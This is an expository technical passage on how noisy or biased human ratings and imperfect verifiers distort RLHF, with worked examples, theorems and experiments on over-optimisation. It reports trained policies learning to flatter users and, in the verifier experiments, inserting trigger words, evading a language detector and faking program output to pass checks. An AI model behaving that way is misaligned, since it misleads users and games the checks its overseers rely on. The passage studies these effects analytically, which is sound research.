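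The compression can put responses in the wrong order if raters never compare them directly. Suppose A, B, C and D have true rewards of 5, 4.8, 0 and 3.8, and raters compare A with C, B with D, and D with C. With the flipped votes, the estimated gaps are 1.08, 0.47 and 1.04. The last two add up to put B 1.51 above C, while A is only 1.08 above C, so B ranks above A. More ratings of the same three pairs would not fix this, but enough direct comparisons of A with B would.

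### Correcting for a known flip rate

If the developer knows $e$, there is a simple remedy. Let $\ell(w,l)$ be the usual loss on a comparison in which the rater chose $w$ over $l$. Chowdhury and colleagues replace it with

$$\frac{(1-e)\,\ell(w,l) - e\,\ell(l,w)}{1-2e}.$$

Averaged over the flips, this corrected loss equals the loss on the unflipped comparison. At $e = 0.25$, each vote counts as one and a half votes for the chosen response and minus half a vote for the rejected one. A 70–30 result becomes $105 - 15 = 90$ against $45 - 35 = 10$, and the fitted gap returns to $\log 9$. In small samples, a corrected count can be negative. For example, nine votes to one become 13 to −3. The correction removes the scale distortion, but the developer still has to pay for the extra ratings.

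Another approach is to include the flips in the predicted probability, so that the reward model predicts a vote share of $e + (1-2e)\,\sigma(\text{gap})$, and fit it by maximum likelihood as usual. The average loss then differs from the loss on clean data, which is why Chowdhury and colleagues set this approach aside, but its minimum can still be in the right place. Weng, He and Zhou (2025), in *Improved Bounds for Private and Robust Alignment*, proved that this approach also reaches a near-optimal rate, so the special loss is unnecessary. The reward-model loss that Wang, Liu and colleagues derive is the same likelihood up to a constant.

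Neither approach supplies the value of $e$, and the vote share alone doesn't determine it. A 70% vote share could come from a 90% preference with a quarter of the votes flipped, or from a 70% preference with none flipped. Chowdhury and colleagues propose choosing the flip rate by cross-validation, and Wang, Liu and colleagues treat it as a setting to tune. Wang, Liu and colleagues also prove that overestimating the noise does no harm, but their proof assumes that every clean preference is certain, so that a split vote can only come from noise. Where people disagree, an overestimate makes their preferences look more certain than they are. For example, if no votes were flipped, assuming $e = 0.29$ would turn a true 70% preference into 98%, and a reward gap of 0.85 into 3.71.

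### Errors that depend on the answer

The assumption that matters most is that flips are equally likely in both directions. *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (2026) drops it and uses two flip rates. If raters who would have picked the better response switch with probability $e_0$, and those who would have picked the worse one switch with probability $e_1$, the better response gets

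$$q = (1-e_0)\,p + e_1(1-p).$$

The order can now reverse even though both rates are below one half. With $e_0 = 0.4$ and $e_1 = 0$, any response that deserves between 50% and 83% of the votes loses its majority. In the business-plan example, the accurate answer deserves 73% of the votes and gets 38%. The result would be the same if 48% of the raters who would have chosen the accurate answer switched to the flattering one and nobody switched the other way.

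A developer can sometimes turn such an error into a harmless one. If raters favour whichever response appears on the left, the developer can randomise the positions so that the better response is on the left half the time. The two flip rates then average out to a single rate that applies to both responses. The ratings become noisier, but the better response keeps its majority. This works because the developer controls the position, and it would not work for a bias towards flattery because nobody can randomise which of two answers flatters the user.

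Correcting for a uniform flip rate $e$ does not fix the order either when most raters prefer the worse response. The correction replaces a vote share $q$ with $(q-e)/(1-2e)$, which moves the share further from one half but never across it, so a response with less than half the votes still has less than half afterwards. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) therefore lets the flip probability vary from case to case, whereas earlier methods apply one rate to the whole dataset. But to restore the right order, the method would have to estimate a flip rate above one half, or very unequal rates in the two directions, on exactly the cases where the majority is wrong. The votes alone may not provide enough evidence for such estimates.

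### Two worlds with the same ratings

Two hypothetical worlds illustrate the limit. On a share $\alpha$ of prompts, the hard prompts, the policy can give response A or response B. A is better by a reward of $g$ in world 1, and B is better by $g$ in world 2. The raters are distorted in one or both worlds so that every vote has the same probability in both.

A training method turns ratings into a policy. Since the ratings have the same distribution in both worlds, so do the policies that come out. Let $s$ be the average probability that the resulting policy gives A on a hard prompt. The expected losses are

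$$L_1 = \alpha g(1-s), \qquad L_2 = \alpha g s, \qquad L_1 + L_2 = \alpha g.$$

The losses in the two worlds add up to $\alpha g$, so at least one of them is $\alpha g/2$ or more. If 10% of prompts are hard ($\alpha = 0.1$) and the reward gap $g$ is 1, the loss in the worse world is at least 0.05. This floor does not depend on the number of ratings.

The business-plan example has the same structure, but with unequal gaps. If raters overrate the flattering answer, choosing it loses 1. If the flattering answer really is worth 1.5, choosing the accurate one loses 0.5. If such prompts make up 10% of the total, the smallest worst-case loss is 0.033. A policy achieves this by giving the accurate answer two-thirds of the time, even though most raters prefer the flattering one. Ordinary RLHF instead treats the votes as correct, so with strong optimisation it loses almost nothing if the raters are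 right and almost 0.1 if they are wrong.

This result limits what a developer can guarantee from the ratings alone. The raters may be right, but their ratings cannot show which world is the real one. If a developer has good evidence from another source, such as a record of which plans later failed, for putting the chance of world 2 at 10%, they can give A and reduce the expected loss to 0.01.

Statisticians have made the same argument for datasets in which a fraction of the data is bad. *Distributionally Robust Optimization and Robust Statistics* (2024) says that, in general, the best achievable worst-case error behaves like the larger of two quantities. One is the error with clean data, which shrinks as the sample grows, and the other is the biggest difference that the bad data could conceal, which does not.

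In Peter Huber's 1964 model, each observation comes from an arbitrary bad source with probability $\epsilon$. According to *Robust Covariance and Scatter Matrix Estimation under Huber's Contamination Model* (2015), no method can then tell apart two distributions that differ by $\epsilon/(1-\epsilon)$ or less. Suppose 10% of votes come from the bad source. A response that would otherwise get 55.6% of the votes drops to 50% if all the bad votes go against it, and one that would otherwise get 44.4% rises to 50% if they all go in its favour, so the two cases look identical. In terms of reward, 10% bad votes can hide a gap of 0.22 in either direction, 20% can hide 0.51, and a third can hide 1.10.

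These figures assume that the bad votes are spread evenly over the prompts. The same share of bad votes does more damage if they are concentrated. *Robust Learning with Optimal Error* (Blanc, 2026) studies this for classification. An adversary who may change a share $\eta$ of the labels can pick two rules that disagree on a share $2\eta$ of cases and flip half the labels there, so that those labels look random under either rule. Changing 5% of the labels is therefore enough to make 10% of cases undecidable. A learner who must give one fixed answer per case can then be wrong on all of them, while one who randomises is wrong on half.

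Blanc found that randomising lowers the error floor under each standard kind of corruption, though not always by half. The table gives the lowest worst-case error rates with unlimited samples when $\eta = 0.1$.

| What the adversary can do | One answer per case | Randomised answers |
|---|---|---|
| Replace each example with probability 0.1 | 11.1% | 5.6% |
| Pick any 10% of the examples and replace them entirely | 20% | 15% |
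| Pick any 10% of the examples and change only their labels | 20% | 10% |

In the middle row, the floor for randomised answers drops from 15% to 10% if the learner knows how often each kind of case occurs. A sample of trustworthy cases without labels is enough for this. An RLHF developer usually has something similar in real users' prompts, which cost much less than ratings. The comparison with RLHF is loose in other ways, because these are error rates rather than losses of reward, and raters do not choose their mistakes to do the most damage.

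### Gaikwad's "Murphy's Laws"

One paper applies the two-world argument to RLHF directly. Gaikwad (2025), in *Murphy's Laws of AI Alignment*, starts from a share $\alpha$ of hard contexts and two worlds whose rewards differ only on those contexts. The reward lost by using the best policy for the wrong world is $\gamma$, averaged over all contexts. Since $\gamma$ already takes account of how rare the hard contexts are, a reward gap of 1 on 10% of prompts gives $\gamma = 0.1$. The strength of the raters' lean on the hard contexts is $\varepsilon$, and elsewhere their votes are coin tosses. The paper's main theorem states that for any learner with at most $n$ queries, the loss in the worse world is at least

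$$\frac{\gamma}{4}\exp(-n\,\alpha\,\kappa), \qquad \kappa = 4\varepsilon\,\mathrm{atanh}(2\varepsilon).$$

The proof measures how much a vote on a hard context reveals about which world the learner is in. It uses the KL divergence $\kappa$ between a coin that lands heads with probability $\tfrac12+\varepsilon$ and one that does so with probability $\tfrac12-\varepsilon$. A share $\alpha$ of the $n$ contexts is hard, so the total information is at most $n\alpha\kappa$. By a standard inequality, the learner therefore guesses the wrong world with probability at least $\tfrac14\exp(-n\alpha\kappa)$, and each wrong guess incurs a loss of $\gamma$.

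A second theorem adds what Gaikwad calls a calibration oracle, a device that flags the hard contexts. The learner discards all other contexts, collects votes on the flagged ones and goes with the majority. To bring the expected loss down to $\eta$, this takes at most

$$Q = \frac{1}{2\alpha\varepsilon^2}\log\frac{\gamma}{\eta}$$

contexts on average. The abstract concludes that without the oracle any algorithm needs "exponentially many samples", and that the oracle overcomes this barrier.

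The theorem does not support that conclusion. Take $\alpha = 0.1$, $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\gamma = 0.1$. Then $\kappa = 0.081$, and with $n = 1{,}000$ queries the bound is

$$0.025 \times \exp(-8.11) \approx 0.0000075,$$

or about 7.5 in a million. At 100 queries it is 0.011, and at 10,000 it is far too small to matter. The exponential is in the error, which falls as queries accumulate. Turned around, the bound says that reaching a loss of 0.001 takes at least 397 queries, and the number grows only with the logarithm of the accuracy required. The formula in the abstract, $\exp(n\alpha\varepsilon^2)$ samples, has the number of queries in its own exponent.

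The oracle doesn't help much in this model either. For a loss of 0.001, the second theorem gives an upper limit of about 2,300 contexts with the oracle, which is more than the lower limit of 397 without it. According to the paper's introduction, the two results match up to constants, so they show no barrier that the oracle overcomes. A learner built to distinguish two known worlds can already identify the contexts where they disagree, so it could flag those itself. The oracle would matter only if there were many candidates for the hard set. It does save labels, since the learner would need votes on only about 230 of the 2,300 contexts.

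The paper's description of the raters has a more basic problem. It says that on hard contexts the label favours the truly better action with probability $\tfrac12+\varepsilon$ in the plus world and $\tfrac12-\varepsilon$ in the minus world. Let A be the better action in the plus world and B in the minus world. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, A gets 60% of the votes in the plus world. In the minus world B gets 40%, so A gets 60% again. The votes have the same distribution in both worlds, so their KL divergence is 0 rather than $\kappa$. A majority vote favours A in both worlds, however many votes the learner collects and however accurately the oracle flags the hard contexts.

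The calculation of $\kappa$ would be right if the learner could see whether each vote was correct, but that requires already knowing the better action. It would also be right if raters favoured the better action 60% of the time in both worlds, but then the ratings would not be misleading. They would be equivalent to always-correct votes flipped at random 40% of the time, so the error would go to zero.

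The paper describes one model in words but uses a different one in its proof. In the model described in words, the two-world argument applies and the worst-case loss never falls below $\gamma/2 = 0.05$, a much stronger result than the theorem. In the model used in the proof, the errors average out. The problem remains in the third version, dated September 15, 2025, which was still the latest in December 2025 and is described in its text as a working paper open to critique. The paper also describes simulations that would test the bound, but reports no results from them.

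Knowing where ratings are unreliable is still useful if the developer can get better ratings there. Suppose experts are right 90% of the time on the flagged prompts, and the distortion runs the same way on all of them. Gaikwad's majority-vote calculation then applies with $\varepsilon = 0.4$, and 15 expert judgements would be enough to reduce the loss from 0.1 to 0.001. The second source of judgements removes the floor. Gaikwad's suggestions for building an oracle include a held-out set of audited contexts and disagreement between two preference models. An audit adds new information about the right answer, whereas two models trained on the same distorted ratings may agree and both be wrong.

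### How the floor grows with corruption

The two-world argument shows that a floor exists. Upper bounds show how close to it a good method can get, and how much a developer gains by reducing the share of bad ratings. Weng and colleagues treat random and systematic error together. In their model, raters' choices follow Bradley-Terry, a random mechanism flips some of them at a known rate $e$, and each vote comes from an arbitrary bad source with probability $\alpha$. (They have privacy in mind, since deliberate random flips can hide what an individual rater chose.) For a method that fits the preferences by least squares, the shortfall in reward is at most of order

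$$\kappa^*\left(\frac{1}{1-2e}\sqrt{\frac{\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}} + \alpha\right).$$

Here $|\Pi|$ is the number of candidate policies, $\delta$ is the permitted chance that the bound fails, and $\kappa^*$, which is unrelated to Gaikwad's $\kappa$, measures how poorly the rated responses cover what the best policy would produce. As $n$ grows, the error from random flips vanishes, but a floor proportional to $\alpha$ remains. An earlier analysis of the same method gave a floor proportional to $\sqrt\alpha$. At 1% corruption, the new floor is 0.01 instead of 0.1, before constants. Weng and colleagues also cite matching lower bounds for estimating the preferences, so no method could remove the floor at that step.

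The bound above holds when the bad votes enter before the random flips. If they enter afterwards, the floor rises to $\alpha/(1-2e)$. Suppose a pair is evenly split, $e = 0.25$, and 5% of votes come from raters who always choose the same response. If the flips affect those votes too, they dilute their effect, and correcting for the flips leaves a shift of 2.5 percentage points. If the flips affect only the other votes, the bad votes still shift the raw vote share by 2.5 points, but the correction doubles that shift to 5, so correcting for random error can magnify a systematic one. The first case resembles careless raters who also like flattery, and the second resembles a small group of determined partisans among careless raters.

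Every term is multiplied by $\kappa^*$, so the floor is higher when raters rarely saw the kinds of responses the best policy would give. Collecting new comparisons during training replaces $\kappa^*$ with a coefficient that depends on the set of possible policies rather than on a fixed dataset, but it does not remove the $\alpha$ term.

Coverage matters even more when an adversary can choose which data to corrupt. Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2026), in *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback*, assume an attacker who sees the whole dataset and changes up to a share $\epsilon$ of it, both responses and votes. Several policies act at once in their model, and they measure distance from Nash equilibrium by how much each policy could gain by changing its own behaviour. If the data cover every relevant direction, the floor is roughly proportional to $\epsilon$.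 If the data cover only the equilibrium and one-player departures from it, the best guarantee they obtain is proportional to $\sqrt\epsilon$, so halving the guaranteed loss means removing three-quarters of the corruption. They report that earlier work on a single policy shows the same difference between full and partial coverage.

This does not contradict the improved bound from Weng and colleagues, which assumes that the bad source affects each vote with the same probability and cannot be aimed at particular votes. But the difference between the two models matters for sycophancy. Describing the business-plan distortion as Huber corruption requires a bad share of 48% on those prompts. The Huber model has only one $\alpha$, so that share must apply to all prompts, which makes the bound almost useless. An attacker who can choose targets would switch only votes for the accurate answer, and lowering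 that answer's share from 73% to 38% takes about 35% of the votes on those prompts. If such prompts are a tenth of the total, that is only 3.5% of all votes. The model with a targeted attacker therefore describes the distortion better, although it gives a weaker guarantee.

The methods behind these guarantees are pessimistic. *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2024) finds the set of reward models that the corrupted data cannot rule out, then looks for a policy that does well under the worst of them. Nika and colleagues begin with a trimmed form of maximum likelihood, which limits the influence of comparisons that fit badly. Trimming works well against scattered errors, but when most raters share a mistake, it may limit the influence of the correct comparisons instead.

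All of these bounds assume that a minority of ratings is bad and the rest are fine. Shi, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences*, instead allow every rating to be slightly off, which seems closer to what the studies of real raters found. A learner collects ratings from $M$ sources in each of $K$ rounds. For each source, $\omega$ limits the total difference, over all rounds, between its choice probabilities and those of an ideal rater. Shi and colleagues give a method whose total shortfall in reward is of order

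$$\sqrt{K/M} + \omega,$$

ignoring logarithmic factors, and they prove that no method can do better in the worst case than the larger of the two terms.

Dividing by $K$ gives the average shortfall per round, $1/\sqrt{KM} + \omega/K$. The first term shrinks to zero as ratings accumulate, but the second does so only if the raters' errors become rarer or smaller over time. If every source is off by 3 percentage points in every round, as in the example of raters under strain, $\omega$ is $0.03K$ and the average loss levels off at around 0.03. With 10,000 rounds and 4 sources, the first term, which reflects random error, is only 0.005. Quadrupling the number of sources would halve it but not reduce the 0.03, because the model allows all the sources to err in the same direction.

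Ignoring the imperfection can cause a larger loss than the imperfection itself. Shi and colleagues construct a case in which a learner that pools all the labels and treats them as unbiased has a total loss of order $\omega\sqrt K$ over $K$ rounds, up to a maximum of $K$. Suppose there are 10,000 rounds, 4 sources and $\omega = 10$, which is an average error of a tenth of a percentage point. The pooling learner then loses about 1,000, while their method, which gives comparisons different weights, loses about 60. These figures leave out constants and the case is built to be the worst possible, so the ratio in a real training run could be much smaller.

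## What stronger optimisation does with a biased reward

An error floor limits what a developer can guarantee from flawed ratings. How much a particular policy loses also depends on how strongly the developer optimises it, which the KL weight $\beta$ controls. Suppose the developer has fitted a reward $\hat r = r + b$ and keeps it fixed. The policy's best response is then the $\pi^*$ derived earlier, and we can track its true reward as $\beta$ shrinks.

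### The business-plan example solved

In the business-plan example, the learned reward is 1 for the accurate answer and 1.5 for the flattering one. If the starting policy gives them equal probability, the trained policy flatters with probability $\sigma(0.5/\beta)$. The probability of flattery rises from 0.50 before training to 0.62 at $\beta = 1$ and 0.993 at $\beta = 0.1$. Since only the accurate answer has true reward, the average true reward falls from 0.50 to 0.38 and then to 0.007. The average learned reward, which is all the developer sees, rises from 1.25 to 1.31 and then to 1.50.

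At $\beta = 1$ the policy flatters exactly as often as raters voted for flattery. Stronger optimisation turns their 62% majority into near-certainty.

A better starting policy delays this but doesn't prevent it. If the policy initially flatters 1% of the time, optimisation raises that to 1.6% at $\beta = 1$, 60% at $\beta = 0.1$ and 99.6% at $\beta = 0.05$.

### The covariance rule

The same calculation works for any number of responses. Write $\lambda = 1/\beta$ for the strength of optimisation, so that $\pi_\lambda(y) = \pi_0(y)\,e^{\lambda \hat r(y)}/Z$ for a given prompt. Taking the logarithm and differentiating gives

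$$\frac{d}{d\lambda}\log \pi_\lambda(y) = \hat r(y) - \mathbb{E}_\lambda[\hat r].$$

A response gains probability if its learned reward is above the policy's current average, and loses probability if it is below. Multiplying by $r(y)\,\pi_\lambda(y)$ and summing over responses gives the effect on true reward:

$$\frac{d}{d\lambda}\,\mathbb{E}_\lambda[r] = \mathbb{E}_\lambda[r\,\hat r] - \mathbb{E}_\lambda[r]\,\mathbb{E}_\lambda[\hat r] = \mathrm{Cov}_\lambda(r, \hat r).$$

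True reward therefore changes at a rate equal to its covariance with the learned reward over the current policy's responses. With several prompts, the rate is the average of the within-prompt covariances. Replacing $r$ with $\hat r$ shows that the learned reward changes at the rate $\mathrm{Var}_\lambda(\hat r)$. This variance is never negative, so the learned reward never falls, even if the true reward does.

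Since $\hat r = r + b$, the covariance equals $\mathrm{Var}(r) + \mathrm{Cov}(r,b)$. A bias does harm only if it favours worse responses strongly enough to outweigh real differences in quality. In the business-plan example, the two terms start at 0.25 and −0.375, so true reward falls from the first step.

Gaikwad applies the same identity to the mix of prompts. If the learned score is higher on the hard prompts, optimising the mix gives those prompts more weight. In ordinary RLHF, the developer or the users choose the prompts, so the identity matters more when applied to responses.

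### Why true reward can rise first and fall later

The covariance depends on the current policy, so it can change sign during training. We can add a third answer to the business-plan example, an off-topic reply that has a true reward of −2 and that raters judge correctly. The starting policy gives all three answers equal probability.

| $\beta$ | Off-topic | Accurate | Flattering | Learned reward | True reward |
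|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 33% | 33% | 33% | 0.17 | −0.33 |
| 1 | 2% | 37% | 61% | 1.25 | 0.33 |
| 0.5 | 0.1% | 27% | 73% | 1.36 | 0.27 |
| 0.1 | 0% | 0.7% | 99.3% | 1.50 | 0.007 |

At first, most of the variation in learned reward comes from the difference between off-topic and relevant replies, which the raters judged correctly. Once off-topic replies have almost disappeared, the remaining variation is between accurate and flattering replies, which the raters judged incorrectly. True reward peaks at about $\beta = 0.93$.

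The peak would not occur if true and learned reward were jointly normal under the starting policy. In that case, optimisation shifts both averages but leaves the covariance unchanged, so average true reward either keeps rising or keeps falling. A turning point requires the two rewards to be related differently in high-scoring responses than in ordinary responses.

*Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) explains another reason for such a difference: the reward model becomes less reliable as the policy moves away from $\pi_0$. Small samples can have the same effect. In the basic model, a response that wins its only comparison has a vote share of 100% and hence an infinite fitted reward. *Iterative Data Smoothing* (2024) shows that maximum-likelihood rewards lead to over-optimisation when data are finite. More ratings reduce this kind of error but not a shared bias.

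An average over prompts can hide this fall. Suppose flattery sways the raters on 10% of prompts, and on the other 90% they correctly see a reward gap of 1 between two equally likely answers. Average true reward rises from 0.50 to a peak of 0.9025 at about $\beta = 0.17$, then falls to 0.90 as $\beta$ approaches zero. By then the policy almost always flatters on the 10%, but the average is only 0.0025 below its peak.

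### Over-optimisation in experiments

Researchers call the later fall *over-optimisation*. It is an instance of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Gao, Schulman and Hilton made the first careful measurements of it in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Because human ratings are expensive, they treated the scores of a 6-billion-parameter reward model, the "gold" model, as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the higher-scoring response as preferred. They then trained smaller reward models on these labels, optimised policies against the smaller models, and scored the results with the gold model.

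Gold reward rose and then fell. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the curve for reinforcement learning fitted

$$R(d) = d\,(a - k\log d),$$

where $a$ and $k$ are constants for a given reward model. Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at $\log d = a/k - 1$. They also tested best-of-$n$ sampling, which draws $n$ responses and keeps the one with the highest learned score. For this method $k\,d$ replaces $k\log d$. They chose that form using data up to $n = 1{,}000$, and it went on to predict the results up to $n = 60{,}000$.

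In their experiments, a KL penalty did not raise the gold reward achieved at a given distance from the starting policy. It made training settle earlier, much as early stopping would, though they warn that this may depend on the training settings. Stopping when the true reward peaks would help in the three-answer example, but on the original two-answer prompt it would be best not to train at all.

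Gao and colleagues also worked out the case of purely random error, where the learned reward is the true reward $X$ plus independent normal noise $Z$. Each extra point of learned reward then brings $\mathrm{Var}(X)/(\mathrm{Var}(X)+\mathrm{Var}(Z))$ points of true reward on average, so with equal variances half of the apparent improvement is real. True reward would never fall, so independent normal noise cannot explain the fall in their curves.

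Over-optimisation also occurs in methods that train without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the same formula to DPO and related methods, using GPT-4's preferences to measure quality. Correcting for response length did not stop the over-optimisation. Retraining the reward model on new feedback slows over-optimisation, with diminishing gains, according to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026).

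Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how far a given amount of data lets a developer optimise. Their model treats the true rewards of responses as independent normal variables with standard deviation $s$. Raising the average of such a variable by $\Delta$ through reweighting costs a KL divergence of at least $\Delta^2/2s^2$, so a KL budget of $K$ allows a gain of at most $s\sqrt{2K}$. With $M$ comparisons, they prove that the gain is at most

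$$s\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}},$$

where $p$ is the chance that a given response is relevant to a given prompt. Spending more KL than about $\log(pM)$ therefore brings no further benefit and risks over-optimisation. Doubling the number of comparisons justifies only about 0.7 more units of KL. With $p = 1$, going from 10,000 comparisons to a million raises the ceiling on the gain by about a fifth.

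To test this, they trained reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons labelled by a 70-billion-parameter gold model. They recorded the peak gold reward each one reached under best-of-$n$ sampling. For the smallest reward model, a curve in $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation and one in $\log M$ explained 99.0%, so the slow growth is better established than its exact form. The pattern held when they drew the labels from a Bradley-Terry model, which reversed a third of them. They selected or reweighted responses from a fixed policy and did not train new policies.

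In a more recent experiment, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026, *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*) used language models to judge short stories. Their gold judge, a 32-billion-parameter model trained on Reddit votes, agreed with 79% of held-out votes. They trained smaller judges to imitate it, and trained policies on the smaller judges' choices with a form of DPO that collects fresh responses during training. They measured quality in Elo points, a rating calculated from wins and losses.

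A 4-billion-parameter policy, trained with a judge of the same size that reasons before it answers, rose to 803 points in the gold judge's ratings and then fell to 501. On the usual Elo scale, the policy at its peak would win about 85% of comparisons against the final one. The final policy also scored below the 542 points another policy reached with an untrained version of the same judge.

A judge's accuracy on a fixed test set poorly predicted the quality of the policy it produced. Judges that reasoned first were more accurate at every size, but judges that gave only a verdict led to higher peaks in policy quality in seven of eight matched comparisons. An intermediate version of one reasoning judge, with 79.2% accuracy, produced a better policy than a later version with 82.3%. A fixed test set measures agreement on the starting distribution, but the result of training depends on the covariance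 under the policy as it changes.

Stronger optimisation does not always cause over-optimisation in practice. When Raychev and colleagues lowered $\beta$ from 0.1 to 0.002 with a verdict-only judge, the peak gold rating rose from 357 to 1,122. The lowest value they tried was the best, so stronger optimisation was still improving the rating in that range. Larger policies peaked earlier under the reasoning judges, at about step 130 for 8 billion parameters and step 320 for 4 billion. Gao and colleagues had found that policy size barely affected the position of the peak, but they measured it in KL divergence rather than training steps.

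All of these gold models are substitutes for the truth, so the curves show how much a reward model loses in copying its teacher but would not show any mistakes the teacher shares with human raters. In one of Raychev and colleagues' runs, the gold judge rated the stories from the policy at its peak highly, even though 94% of them began with the same line. A different language model compared 80 pairs of stories from policies trained with the two types of judge and preferred the story from the verdict-only policy 42 times, which is close to chance.

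### When a KL penalty fails

Developers use a KL penalty partly in the hope that a policy close to the starting one cannot go badly wrong. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that this hope fails if the error in the learned reward has a *heavy tail*. A quantity has a heavy tail if the probability of exceeding $t$ falls more slowly than every exponential. Formally,

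$$e^{st}\,P(\hat r > t) \to \infty \quad \text{as } t \to \infty, \text{ for every } s > 0.$$

Suppose a response from the starting policy has a learned reward above $t$ with probability $1/t^3$, for every $t$ above 1. A new policy could give responses scoring above 100 in 1% of cases and otherwise behave as before. Those responses score 150 on average, so the average learned reward rises by about 1.5, with a KL divergence from the starting policy of 0.082. If the new policy instead gives responses scoring above 10,000 in 0.01% of cases, the average again rises by about 1.5, but the KL divergence is only 0.0017. By going further into the tail, a policy can reach any average learned reward, however high, while keeping the KL divergence as close to zero as desired.

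With a light tail, going further into the tail no longer reduces the KL divergence needed for the same gain. If the probability of exceeding $t$ is $e^{-t}$, the two versions each raise the average by about 1, with KL divergences of 0.94 and 1.00.

The formula for $\pi^*$ fails in the heavy-tailed case too. Its normalising sum $Z$ is the average of $e^{\hat r/\beta}$ under the starting policy, which is infinite however large the penalty $\beta$ is. The policy then has no best response, because it can always get a higher score.

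Kwa and colleagues prove that if the true reward has a light tail, a policy whose KL divergence from the starting policy is near zero cannot have a much higher average true reward. So if rater or model error makes the learned reward heavy-tailed while the true reward is light-tailed, there are policies with an enormous learned reward, almost no KL penalty and no real improvement, an outcome they call catastrophic Goodhart. They prove that such policies exist, but not that training would find them. Training would first have to sample one of the extreme responses, and in the example above, responses scoring over 10,000 occur once in a trillion.

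Scores from existing reward models seem to have light tails. Kwa and colleagues found that the scores the reward model Starling 7B-alpha gave to 16,000 responses from a chat model were roughly normally distributed. They also searched for token sequences with unusually high scores. Putting the best sequence they found into 1% of responses would have increased the KL divergence by 13.35 and the average score by only about 0.02. The search covered a tiny part of the possible text, so it does not rule out more extreme scores.

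A developer can remove heavy tails by capping the reward, but that doesn't make optimisation safe, as the business-plan example shows with rewards that never exceed 1.5. Kwa and colleagues prove that if error and true reward are independent and both light-tailed, and true reward has no upper limit, then weakening the penalty makes true reward grow without limit. True reward rises because independence survives the reweighting, so the covariance in the covariance rule is just the variance of the true reward, which is positive. This proof doesn't cover flattery, which earns its extra reward by replacing criticism, so its error is not independent of its quality.

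Even an error that averages zero at every level of quality may stop improvement. In one example from Kwa and colleagues, true reward is standard normal, and the learned reward has a large random error only when true reward is between −1 and 1. Selecting for ever higher scores then mostly selects large errors. They give the limit of the average true reward as 0, but it should be 1, because responses at the top of that range need a slightly smaller error to reach a high score. With either limit, the average true reward is bounded.

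### Verifiers that err at random

For maths and programming, developers often replace the reward model with an automatic *verifier*, which scores a response 1 if it passes a check and 0 otherwise. Experimenters can start with an accurate verifier and add errors of their choice, so they know the true reward throughout.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, asked whether random errors only slow training or can reverse it. Let the true-positive rate (TPR) be the probability that the verifier accepts a correct response, and the false-positive rate (FPR) the probability that it accepts a wrong one. Their answer depends on

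$$J = \text{TPR} - \text{FPR}.$$

For a single problem, let $w$ be the probability that the policy answers wrongly. GRPO, the algorithm they study, generates a group of responses, subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides by the standard deviation, $S$. After this adjustment, correct responses score higher than wrong ones by $J/S$ on average. In the simplest case, with one kind of correct response and one kind of wrong response, $w$ changes at the rate

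$$\frac{dw}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{J}{S}\,w^2(1-w)^2,$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate. Everything on the right except $J$ is positive, so errors die out if $J$ is positive and take over if it is negative. At $J = 0$ there is no systematic change. This agrees with the covariance rule, because the covariance between correctness and the verifier's verdict is $w(1-w)J$. With the uniform flip rate $e$ from earlier, $J$ equals $1-2e$, the factor by which random flips reduce a majority.

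Rad and colleagues tested the prediction on a 3-billion-parameter model that wrote Python programs. They trained it on 10,239 problems for 1,410 steps with no KL penalty, flipped the verifier's verdicts at random, and ran each condition five times. The model initially solved about 12.8% of the test problems.

| $J$ | False-positive rate | False-negative rate | Solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
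| 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.7 | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0 | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.16% |

The change of direction near $J = 0$ is clear. The claim that noise affects only the speed of learning has less support, because the runs were too short to show whether the noisy ones would catch up. In theory, a KL penalty prevents complete collapse when $J$ is negative, but the policy still ends up worse than it started.

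### Verifiers that err in a pattern

The policy cannot exploit random errors, because no style of answer makes them more likely. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, introduced errors that depended on what the policy wrote. They trained two models, with 1.7 and 7 billion parameters, to add and subtract decimal numbers. With an accurate verifier, both improved from about 20% correct to 90%.

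Wrongly rejecting correct answers usually only delayed learning. In an extreme case, the verifier rejected every answer in English, which at first meant nearly all of them. One model switched to Chinese, the other inserted repetitive English words that caused the language detector to misclassify its answers, and both then learned the arithmetic.

Accepting wrong answers did lasting damage. When the verifier accepted answers that were only close, almost every response was passing by about step 50, which left little to learn from, so accuracy stopped improving. When it accepted anything containing the word "Certainly", accuracy also levelled off below 90%. When the word was "python", accuracy fell to nearly zero.

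The models could put "Certainly" in front of an otherwise normal calculation, but to use "python" they wrote something that looked like a program and then made up its output. Egashira and colleagues measured this difference by checking whether responses containing a trigger scored above or below average on the accurate verifier. They repeated the experiment with many three-token phrases as triggers. Common phrases led to collapse if they went with worse answers and to a plateau if they went with better ones. Rare phrases that went with worse answers tended to disappear before they could do harm.

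The initial error rate was therefore a poor predictor of how well the trained policies did. In another test, one verifier accepted wrong answers within a certain distance on either side of the right one, and another accepted them on one side only. The one-sided verifier made fewer errors at the start, yet the policies trained on it did worse, apparently because it pushed their answers consistently too high or too low.

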